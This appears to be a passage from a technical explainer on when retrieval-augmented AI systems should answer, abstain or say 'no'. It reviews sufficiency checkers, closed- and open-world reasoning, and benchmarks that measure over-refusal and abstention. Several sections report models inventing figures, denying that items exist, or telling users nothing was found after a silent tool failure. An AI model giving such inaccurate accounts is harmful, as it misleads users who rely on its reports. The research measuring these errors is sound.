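P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s))

Here c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and s is 1 if the rater labels the material sufficient and 0 otherwise. The builder fits a, b and d on questions with known answers, then picks a threshold. The system answers when P(wrong) is below the threshold and abstains otherwise.

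Suppose fitting gives a = 2, b = −4 and d = −1.5, and the builder accepts a 20% risk of error. The material on North's fall is sufficient and the model is 90% confident, so P(wrong) is 4% and the system answers. The material on West's wait is insufficient and the model is 60% confident, so P(wrong) is 40% and the system abstains. If the model were 95% confident about West, P(wrong) would be 14% and the system would answer. Answering despite insufficient material keeps correct answers that a plain refusal rule would discard, but it can also let an invented figure through.

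Compared with other ways of deciding when to answer, the method raised the share of attempted questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma got right by 2 to 10 percentage points. The gain over using confidence alone was more than 10 points for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of questions right overall and the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero.

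The threshold works outside the model, so a builder can change it without retraining. Joren and colleagues also tried to train two small models to abstain by changing a fifth of the training answers to "I don't know". When they changed answers only where the context was insufficient, Mistral 7B's abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

The confidence score is the weak point. Chen and colleagues used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news that no model can have memorised, to test four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer. All four scored between 50.3% and 52.0% at telling sufficient material from insufficient, where guessing scores 50%. A larger model might do better than the small one they used, but private data poses the same problem, because the model has no memory of the subject and its confidence doesn't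 reflect that.

Training can improve the confidence score. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sampled ten answers for each subset, and recorded the share that were right. They then trained the model's confidence, measured as its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information", to match those success rates. On questions that needed a chain of three paragraphs, the model was right 6% of the time when it had only the first two. Its confidence in that case was 0.71 before training, because it had risen with every added paragraph. After training, it was 0.16 and rose only when the deciding paragraph was present.

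The two groups disagree about what makes material sufficient. Li, Shung and Stadie count it as sufficient if a particular model can use it to answer correctly, even with help from the model's memory, so the same passages can be sufficient for one model and not for another. Chen and colleagues think sufficiency should depend only on the question and the passages, because a score that rewards remembered answers hides gaps in the evidence. A general assistant can use the first definition, but a system that reports a hospital's figures needs the second.

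### Naming what is missing

A yes-or-no rater can be right for the wrong reason, and its label doesn't indicate what to look for next. Jain and Garimella's method, Identify-then-Verify, requires the model to identify specific missing information and then checks whether it is actually missing.

First, a small model reads the question and the material five times and describes what is missing each time, because single attempts are unstable. For example, the model was asked what Metallica earned from its 2004 tour and given a text saying that the tour had helped raise the band's 2004 earnings to $43.1 million. It judged the material sufficient on one run and insufficient on another. The system turns the five descriptions into embeddings and keeps the one closest on average to the others. If the descriptions differ too much, it can default to "insufficient". Finally, a stronger model, GPT-4o,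 searches the material for the supposedly missing information. If the information is there, the material counts as sufficient.

The method helps most on questions that require inference, where direct yes-or-no prompts do badly. On questions written to confuse models about BBC articles, its accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 63.9% for a rater like Joren's. On the version of MuSiQue that includes unanswerable questions, it was 72.1% compared with 59.5%. On HotpotQA, where the task is mostly to find stated facts, the two were nearly equal in accuracy.

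The checker infers too freely. On FaithEval, which tests strict adherence to the text, it scored 57.6% against the competing rater's 78.1%. Jain and Garimella attribute this to differing standards of sufficiency, and some of their examples support this explanation. When a text says that a chief executive will step down "next year", people can reasonably disagree about whether it gives the date. But another example shows an inference that is wrong by any standard. The question is who owns the rail lines in Victoria, and the text lists only companies that run trains. The checker accepted those companies as the owners, although a sentence removed from the passage had said that the government owns the lines. Instructing the checker to require explicit statements raised its score to 90.2%, but the researchers made that change after studying the errors and did not adjust the competing rater in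 a similar way.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes Certify, a system in which a language model lists the facts a question requires before seeing any passages. Deciding which of two films came out first, for example, requires both release dates, but a text that names both films and gives only one of the dates can look complete to a rater judging it as a whole. Certify searches for each fact separately and checks that the passage is about the right person or thing. A fixed logical rule then allows an answer only if the facts found are enough to derive it.

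Zhang and Sun paired answerable questions with unanswerable copies, for which the passage needed to answer them had been removed from the whole collection. Certify answered about 8% of the unanswerable copies on each of two test sets. When it abstained and the researchers could trace the cause, it identified the deleted fact 87.6% of the time. But this caution also meant fewer correct answers. On MuSiQue, Certify correctly answered 30.8% of the answerable questions, compared with 47.2% for Search-R1, a model trained to search, though Search-R1 also answered 81.5% of the unanswerable copies.

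A simpler option is to put the check in the answering prompt. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had four recent models list the evidence present and missing and judge whether it was sufficient before answering medical questions. Overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7% according to one automatic judge, but the reduction was about half as large according to a second. On cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 lost 2 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 58, so a builder should test such a prompt on answerable questions with the exact model that will use it.

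### Small checkers that run before the model

Using a large model to rate every search adds cost and delay. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a set of small models that estimates sufficiency in 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor, without generating an answer. It adds up three scores. The first comes from matching short stretches of the question against the passages, to find parts of the question that no passage covers. The second comes from a small question-answering model and measures whether any passage contains text that the model scores higher than "no answer". The third comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as it processes the question and the five best passages together, and indicates whether those passages suffice as a set.

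In tests on pairs of cases, one with sufficient material and one without, RINSE gave the sufficient case the higher score 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' prompt. Part of that difference arises because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, which tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half a success. On SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones, GPT-6 Luna scored 79.9% and RINSE scored 68.4%.

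Ranking pairs is easier than deciding whether to answer. When Chen and colleagues ran RINSE as a check before their twelve open models answered, the models still answered 51.1% of the insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and they answered 78.3% of the sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. In a thousand questions split evenly between the two kinds, that means about 63 fewer unsupported answers and 39 fewer answers to questions that the material did settle.

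Builders who test a checker on their own data should watch for accidental clues. If the insufficient cases pair passages with unrelated questions, a program can identify them by counting shared words. On SQuAD 2.0, this method scored 99.3% against unrelated questions but only 57.3% against unanswerable questions that people had written about the passage. In another data set, a program that used only the number of passages scored 89.1%. For the hospital table, replacing the row that answers the question with a similar row is therefore better than deleting it.

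### Where a yes-or-no label fails

A single label causes problems even when the rater makes no mistakes. When the manager asks how far North's wait fell and why, the table shows the three-week fall but not the reason, so the correct label is "insufficient". A system that abstains on that label withholds the three-week figure too. This is a *partly covered question*, one that the material answers only in part.

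Joren and colleagues suggest finer labels as future work, and later work has added them. *MARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about documents, has a middle label, "Partially Sufficient". *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican financial rules, records whether support is full, partial or absent, with quotations that a reader can check. The audit compares the passages with a known correct answer, so its method suits testing better than live use.

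A middle label can still cover two situations that need different replies. When a question depends on a chain of three paragraphs and the last is missing, the retrieved material usually doesn't answer any part of the question. For the question about North, the material fully answers one part. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) produces a list of gaps to guide another search, but such a list doesn't show what the model can already answer. If the system first splits the question and then checks each part, it finds the material sufficient for the part about the fall and insufficient for the part about the reason, so the model can answer the first and abstain on the second.

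## Deciding when a missing entry means "no"

A sufficiency check looks for the row or sentence that answers a question, but when the true answer is "no", there may not be one. Suppose the manager asks whether any hospital had a median wait over 20 weeks. The highest figure in the table is South's 15, but a model would see the same figures if the table left out a hospital with a wait of 25 weeks. The model can therefore answer "no" only if the table covers every hospital the manager is asking about, although a single row over 20 would justify a "yes" even in a partial table.

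Models often answer "no" without checking whether a missing entry means that. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a user who asked how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing that month.

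### Closed and open worlds

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) described two ways for a computer to treat a fact that it can't find. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything the system can't derive from its database is false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the system infers that the flight doesn't connect the two cities. Under the *open-world assumption*, a fact that the system can't derive is unknown.

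Reiter also describes a small table showing which of four teachers teach which students. If a user asks who does not teach student B, an open-world system can't name anyone, because the table records only who teaches whom. A closed-world system names the two teachers who have no entry for B. The database could instead store every negative fact, but these usually far outnumber the positive ones.

The closed-world assumption saves this effort, but Reiter warns that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. He thought most applications met this condition. An airline's list of its own flights probably does, but the few top-ranked passages that a search returns usually don't.

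The assumption can even contradict the data. Suppose we know from the report that either North or South missed a target, but not which. The system can't derive that North missed it, so it concludes that North didn't, and it reaches the same conclusion about South. Reiter shows that this can't happen in a database made up only of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion, but written reports contain many other kinds of statements.

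The closed-world and open-world assumptions both fail when applied to everything. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a database that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. A closed-world system correctly answers that she wasn't an Australian citizen, but wrongly answers that she wasn't a French one. An open-world system avoids that mistake but can never answer "no" from a missing entry.

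### Statements of completeness

Database researchers therefore let a source be closed for some subjects and open for others. A *completeness statement* specifies a part of the source that has no gaps. In an example from *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, a source lists every actor in the films directed by Quentin Tarantino. A system can then conclude that an actor missing from those cast lists was in none of his films, but it can't do the same for other directors' films. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) credits Motro and Levy with some of the earliest database work on this idea.

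A known total can also help decide whether a missing entry means "no". Razniewski and colleagues suppose that Curie received 37 awards and that a database lists two of them, or about 5%. Nobody should use that database to deny that she won a particular prize. A table of three hospitals is incomplete if the health authority's report mentions four in the region, but no hospital is missing if the report mentions only those three.

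When nothing states that a source is complete or gives a total, a system might guess that it is complete. A common guess is that if a source has at least one value of some kind for a person or thing, it has all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true. It is safe for birthplaces, because everyone has only one. But the source has waiting times for East hospital for 2022 and 2024, so the guess would imply that the hospital had no waiting time in 2023.

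Health records show why an empty list needs an explanation. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging medical data, has a code, "nil known", for a list that is empty because a clinician investigated and found nothing to record. By definition, this code is a positive statement by a clinician, not a computer's default. A separate code, "not asked", means that nobody has looked yet. When an allergy list is empty, only "nil known" supports telling a doctor that the patient has no known allergies.

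### The scope rule

A source can be complete and still not cover the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, build this into a rule for questions where nothing in the material supports a "yes". Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) the scope of the evidence. The correct answer is

"no", if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E);

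"unknown", otherwise.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the question's scope also lies in the evidence's scope.

Their example is a question about a fictional conference: did any MLConf 2024 paper, in any track, have a title containing "calibrated retrieval"? The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The list is the same in three versions of the example, but its description changes:

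- If the titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because other papers may exist.
- If they are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no".
- If they are the official index of the main track, the answer is "unknown". The index is complete, but the paper could be in another track.

The same rule settles different versions of the manager's question.

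| Question | What the model knows about the table | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did North, South or East have a median wait over 20 weeks in 2024? | Only the figures | No |
| Did any hospital in the region have one in 2024? | Only the figures | Unknown |
| Did any hospital in the region have one in 2024? | It lists every hospital in the region | No |
| Did any hospital in the region have one between 2022 and 2024? | It lists every hospital in the region | Unknown |
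| Did any patient in the region wait over 20 weeks in 2024? | It lists every hospital in the region | Unknown |

The question about the three named hospitals can be answered without a statement that the list is complete. Each hospital has only one median wait per year, so a recorded median of 9 weeks rules out a median over 20 that year. Over the three years, the answer is unknown because East's 2023 figure is blank, and a complete list of hospitals doesn't fill in a missing figure. The question about patients also remains open, because some people could have waited 30 weeks even where the median was 9. Even where the answer is "unknown", the model can report that no recorded median exceeds 15 weeks.

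Min and colleagues distinguish mismatches of period, hierarchy level, population and attribute between a question and a complete source. With hospital data, a user might ask about a calendar year when the source covers a financial year, a region when it covers a country, adults when it covers all patients, or medians when it covers longest waits. The period also matters when a question is about the present, because West could exist today even if it is missing from a list of hospitals that was complete in 2024. A model that denies West's existence because of that list commits *premise denial*, which means asserting that something named in the question doesn't exist when the model can't know this.

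### Testing models on the rule

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA to find out whether models follow the scope rule. They measure two errors. *Over-closure* means answering "no" from data that doesn't cover the whole question, as in the Green Fields example. *Under-closure* means answering "unknown" when complete data justifies "no". It is a form of over-refusal. The rates are

over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | correct answer is "unknown")

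under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | correct answer is "no").

A model that always answers "no" has an over-closure rate of 100% and an under-closure rate of 0%, and one that always answers "unknown" has the reverse. Both are right half the time on a balanced test.

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about student records, grant eligibility, reasons not to give a drug, legal rules, and catalogues. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, but only one has evidence that covers the question. The other example's evidence is partial in half of the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the rest. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers "no" to one example and "unknown" to the other, so it can't score by always giving the same answer.

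The examples fall into four groups. Some state outright that the source is complete, as in "this is the complete list", and some paraphrase this, as in "the official registry of all" items of some kind. Others only imply it through the source's name. In one such pair, the same paper titles come from either the "master index" or the "highlights digest" of a conference. The last group prominently mentions a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown covers the question.

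The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all fairly small models. The table gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate, in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
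| Rule and a bias toward "unknown" | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |

With the default prompt, all three models made over-closure errors more often than under-closure errors. Gemma answered "no" so often that it got only 23.2% of the pairs right, about what random guessing would achieve. Even the default prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer and offered only two labels. Ordinary questions don't give that hint, so these rates may not match what users would see.

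### Lists that are only implicitly partial

The models did worst when only the source's name indicated whether a list was complete. Under four prompts (the default, the stated rule, the rule followed by step-by-step reasoning, and a structured form called a certificate), they recognised implicitly partial lists as partial only 0% to 28% of the time. They answered correctly for 82% to 100% of implicitly complete lists. Under three of these prompts, Gemma treated every "highlights digest", "activity feed", "update bulletin" and "briefing summary" as complete.

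The correct labels come from the rules that generated the examples, not from human readers, and some people might be unsure whether an "update bulletin" is a partial source. But a highlights digest clearly leaves things out, and the models did badly on all four kinds of partial source.

With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the three models got 95% to 100% of the complete-and-partial pairs right when the evidence stated or paraphrased its coverage, but only 6% to 15% right when the evidence just implied it. Labeling a set of passages "the 20 best matches, not a full list" therefore removes much of the difficulty, at least for models like these.

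### Why prompts trade one error for the other

Stating the rule reduced both errors for Qwen. For Haiku, it cut over-closure by 27.5 percentage points but raised under-closure by 7.8 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning then raised the share of pairs that each model got right from 60.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, 67.1% to 79.8% for Haiku and 50.5% to 70.9% for Gemma.

These averages include some losses. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on complete evidence and by 34.8 points on evidence labelled as partial. It fell by 3.8 points on implicitly partial evidence and by 11.1 points on evidence that was complete for the wrong scope. A builder who tests only on clearly labelled lists would miss these losses.

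Telling the models to answer "unknown" when unsure halved Qwen's over-closure rate and more than doubled its under-closure rate. Self-checking, in which the model reviews its first label and may change it, lowered Qwen's over-closure rate and raised its under-closure rate further. Qwen then recognised 57.7% of the implicitly partial lists, the best result in the study, but correctly answered "no" for only 53.8% of the implicitly complete ones. Gemma, however, answered "no" more often after self-checking, which raised its over-closure rate from 44.6% to 51.8%.

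A second look may achieve little without new information. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables of candidates in which one field was marked as not supplied. The prompt defined this as unknown, not false, and the model had a tool for looking up the field. In 33 of 512 responses, the model named a winner without enough evidence. In one of them, it restated the rule and then eliminated a rival because it could not confirm the missing field. When Bronder replayed the 33 cases, the model kept every answer if the lookup returned nothing, but withdrew every one if the lookup returned a value that undermined the answer. Gemma 4 31B used the tool every time and never made the error.

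The same trade-off affects automatic fact-checkers. *LLMpedia* (2026), a system for writing out a model's encyclopaedic knowledge and checking it, instructs its checker to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it. Without this rule, a checker tends to treat a missing mention as a contradiction. The rule suits evidence from the open web, but it would cause under-closure if applied to a complete list of hospitals. The checker would mark a claim that West is on the list as "insufficient" instead of false.

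### Real documents

CROWN-QA also has 1,599 examples from real documents, namely the proceedings of language-technology conferences and American drug labels. The examples come in sets of three. In one set, the question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model gets either the full section, one complete subsection, or the label's highlights, which state that they don't include all the information needed to use the drug. None of the three texts contains the phrase, but only the full section justifies answering "no".

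On the conference questions, a prompt that helped one model could make another's answers much worse. When the prompt stated the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even when it had both full indexes the question covered. With the same prompt, Gemma answered "no" to every question whose correct answer was "unknown".

Adding step-by-step reasoning fixed most of the errors with indexes that were complete but covered too narrow a scope. All three models then recognised at least 93% of these indexes. Partial lists of titles remained difficult, with 66.5% correct for Qwen, 27.8% for Haiku and 3.4% for Gemma. With the same prompt, the models did much better on the drug-label highlights, which state that they are incomplete, and got 85% to 100% of them right.

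### A certificate with three fields

Min and colleagues also had the models fill in a certificate instead of choosing a label. Its fields are the scope of the question, the scope of the evidence (including whether that coverage is complete), and whether the evidence covers the whole question (true or false). A fixed program then turns "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown".

For the manager's question about the region from 2022 to 2024, the certificate would contain:

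- **Scope asked:** median waits at every hospital in the region, 2022 to 2024
- **Scope covered:** North, South and East for those years, except East in 2023; no information on whether the region has other hospitals
- **Verdict:** false

Compared with the stated rule, the certificate raised the share of correct pairs from 60.0% to 66.1% for Qwen and from 67.1% to 75.8% for Haiku, but lowered it from 50.5% to 42.6% for Gemma. A reader can also use the certificate to see which step went wrong. The researchers checked the fields of every incorrect certificate in order and recorded the first field with an error.

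| First incorrect field | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope asked | 24.4% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Scope covered | 50.1% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Verdict | 25.5% | 30.7% | 1.3% |

Most often, the models understood the question but misdescribed the evidence, for example by treating a digest as a full index. The fields record only what a model wrote, which may not match how it reached its verdict. Even so, the result suggests that the application could fill in the second field, since its builder usually knows better than the model what a data source includes. The model would then work out the scope of the question and compare it with that field. None of the prompts in the study did this, but the high scores on explicitly labelled evidence suggest that it would help.

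### Larger models

The CROWN-QA results don't show how the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do. Those models might well recognise that a highlights digest is partial, but they might also make the opposite error more often. Results from the three small models vary too much to project a trend from them.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six other models, some of them larger, on a task that is easier because the prompt states which assumption applies, so the model doesn't have to infer whether the data is complete. In one example, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The facts show that it passed its tests but include nothing about approval. The statement that it may go live is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. Under a local version of the closed-world assumption,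 it is false only if the prompt lists permission to go live among the subjects for which the data is complete.

The researchers tested each model on 320 such scenarios under all three assumptions. In 192 of them, the right answer depends on the assumption. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, got all three versions right in 99.3% of these 192 scenarios. Two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, did so in 77.4% and 78.5%, and Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout did so in only 18.2%. Maverick's score shows that a model can follow a stated assumption almost perfectly, but newer models don't necessarily do this as well.

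Per-question accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. A program that always applied the same assumption, whatever the prompt stated, would get 70% of the questions right but none of the 192 scenarios right.

The main error was also the reverse of the one in CROWN-QA. Under the local assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 never answered "false" when the correct answer was "unknown". But when the prompt listed the relevant subject as complete, they correctly answered "false" only 62% and 57% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were "unknown". When asked for a decision instead of a truth value, both models requested more information in over a fifth of the cases where they should have refused permission.

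The two tests differ in too many ways to establish why the errors reversed. CROWN-QA uses everyday descriptions of sources, while *ClosureBench* uses formal facts and rules generated from templates. So a builder can't assume that a model leans toward "no" or "unknown". The builder can find out by writing matched pairs from their own data, such as the hospital table with and without the statement that it lists every hospital, and counting both kinds of error.

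### Empty and shortened results

The scope rule works only if the application knows what its search covered. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the request used the service's own term, "vp". When the request used "vice_president" instead, the service returned no one and reported success. When the request used "vp" but wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size limit.

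The service had searched for a term it didn't use, so the result of zero was not evidence about vice presidents. The search that ignored company size was too broad, so its count of 160,884 didn't answer the question. If that search had found nobody, it would still have justified a "no" for the smaller group of companies.

Li, Guo and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks that ran into failures like these. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% they made up a figure. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89 on terms that the original description had only illustrated by example. The researchers work for Monid, whose service relayed the calls.

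A result can also be incomplete without being empty. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific data tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but lost information or functions without warning. Incomplete data was the most common problem. In a typical case, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the model presents them as the full set. The researchers looked for tools with signs of trouble in their documentation, so the count doesn't indicate how common such faults are in general. The model usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a result might have been cut short.

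The code that runs a query can record much of what the model needs, including the filters it applied, the number of matching rows and the number it passed on. It should also record any blank cells it skipped. If the code searches the hospital table for waits over 20 weeks, SQL returns nothing, because it leaves out blanks when it compares values. The code could attach a coverage note to that empty result, stating that it checked eight figures and skipped East's for 2023. The model could then answer "no" for the eight and say that the ninth is unknown.

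## Searching again when the first results fall short

When someone asks for West's hospital waiting time in 2024 and the first ten chunks don't contain it, the figure may still be somewhere in the collection. The system can fetch more passages, rewrite the query, or let the model read the results and write follow-up queries. Any of these might find the figure, but they also give the model more text about waiting times. If the collection has no figure for West, that extra text can make the model less likely to answer that the figure is missing.

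### A test built around a cut-off date

*DeclineCraft*, published in October 2026, measures both effects. The models searched a 2,642-page copy of the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The researchers generated 700 questions that those pages answer. Another 300 questions depend on facts from pages created after that date. The searchable pages don't contain those facts, and an audit found no sign that the models had learned them in training.

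Each question opens with a short scene from the game, which tends to draw the search towards familiar pages. In one, a player is jumping a fence on horseback and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The search returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. Three models failed or succeeded in different ways:

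- Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. This is an abstention.
- Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode on, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. It then offered the value for golden armor. This is a premise denial, followed by a substitution.
- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, gave a figure of 8 points. This is an invention.

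Only the first reply counts towards the benchmark's main measure:

correct abstention rate = unanswerable questions on which the model only admits that it lacks the answer / all unanswerable questions.

Replies that admit the gap but then guess don't count, nor do replies that deny the item exists. A language model sorts the replies into these groups. On a sample of 70, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 96% of the time.

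A model can't reliably deny a question's premise when its sources have a cut-off date. A copy of the wiki from March 2025 can show what the wiki listed then, but the player is asking about the game today. If an item is missing from even a complete copy, it may never have existed or it may have been added later. The model can conclude only that its sources, which run to March 2025, don't mention the item. A player who has just picked up the armor will spot a mistaken denial, but another program reading the reply may record 0 points.

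### More text, fewer admissions

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering. The figures below are averages over the resulting 40 configurations.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denials on unanswerable questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
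| Answerable questions attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search, which returned five passages, helped the models answer far more questions correctly and made them much more likely to abstain when they lacked the answer. In each further round, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and, if not, wrote up to five follow-up questions, which retrieved up to five more passages. With these extra rounds, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the first search had already returned the passage needed for 91.0% of the answerable questions.

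One question is about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, correctly abstained after one search. With more rounds of searching, it found the page on Magma Cubes, treated "Sulfur Cube" as another name for them, and listed three sizes as the answer.

The experiment can't isolate what caused the drop, because the further rounds add passages, change the queries and ask the model to assess whether the context is sufficient, though not whether to answer. A separate comparison on 11 models suggests that extra text is part of the cause. Their average correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages from a single search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with the further rounds. In a run on eight models, though, using ten passages raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.2%.

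Improving the search had a similar effect. One model rewrote each question into three search queries, and another reranked the results by relevance. Across 12 models, the average rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. All 12 models moved in the same direction, though few of the individual differences were statistically significant.

Results from assistants that search past conversations are more mixed. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested 209 questions about things the conversations never mention. With three retrieved passages, the assistant correctly abstained on 63.6% of them using plain similarity search, compared with 54.1% and 48.8% using two rerankers. With 20 passages, the rate for plain search fell to 47.8%, slightly below the rates for the rerankers. Reranking doesn't always reduce correct abstention, but it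 can, so a builder who adds it should test unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones.

### Reasoning, size and release date

Without retrieval, turning on reasoning lowered the correct abstention rate in *DeclineCraft* by 14 points on average, and the drop was significant for 8 of the 13 models. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Across matched pairs of replies, 372 abstentions turned into denials and only 51 changed the other way. With one search, reasoning raised the rate by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven, so the average effect across all 13 was close to zero.

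Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. With one search and reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next on 13.0%, although both attempted more than 95% of the answerable ones. Builders therefore have to measure abstention for each model, because a larger or newer model may not be better at it.

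Some of these results depend on treating a premise denial as a failure. If denials counted as abstentions, reasoning would no longer hurt performance on average, and newer models would score better than older ones. The effect of searching again would remain, with rates of 49.5% without retrieval, 70.2% after one search and 63.9% after further rounds. The prompt also didn't include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding one might prevent some denials, but the researchers didn't test this.

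### Questions that no search can settle

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies over-searching, in which a model keeps searching after more searches have stopped improving its results. Half of the study's 1,188 questions have answers. The rest ask about something nobody knows (who won the 2030 World Cup), assume something false (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the American state). The researchers paired the two halves by length and similar wording. They ran nine models with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question.

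With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Abstention on the unanswerable ones fell by about 7 points to 47.7%, but more than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2.5 points on average, so for most of these models, having a search tool only modestly reduced correct abstention.

Individual failures can still be striking. When asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi K2, a Chinese open model from 2025, correctly said that no verified location exists. But after one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

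The documents partly explain this, since people mostly write about what is known. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents contained any sign that the question had no answer. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions when all the retrieved documents contained such a sign, and on 16% to 20% when none did. The questions in these groups may differ in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. In a hospital system, though, the builder can add such signs, such as a sentence in the report stating that West's figures are not yet available, which the search could then retrieve.

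Xie and colleagues measure cost as

cost per correct response = total cost / number of correct answers and correct abstentions,

where the cost of a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. Search doubled this from 382 to 765 on average. They also varied the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025. With no searching, its average score across the two kinds of question was 57.4%. It reached 60.9% with a limit of three turns and was down to 60.1% with a limit of 19, at almost twice the cost per correct response.

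They tried four remedies, with these average results over six models:

| Remedy | Answer accuracy | Correct abstention | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warn that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Add examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
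| Add documents explaining why information is missing | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The one-line warning is easy to add, but its effect varies by model. With it, Llama 3.3 70B's answer accuracy fell by 5.5 points, while Qwen3-235B's accuracy did not fall and its rate of correct abstention rose by 16 points.

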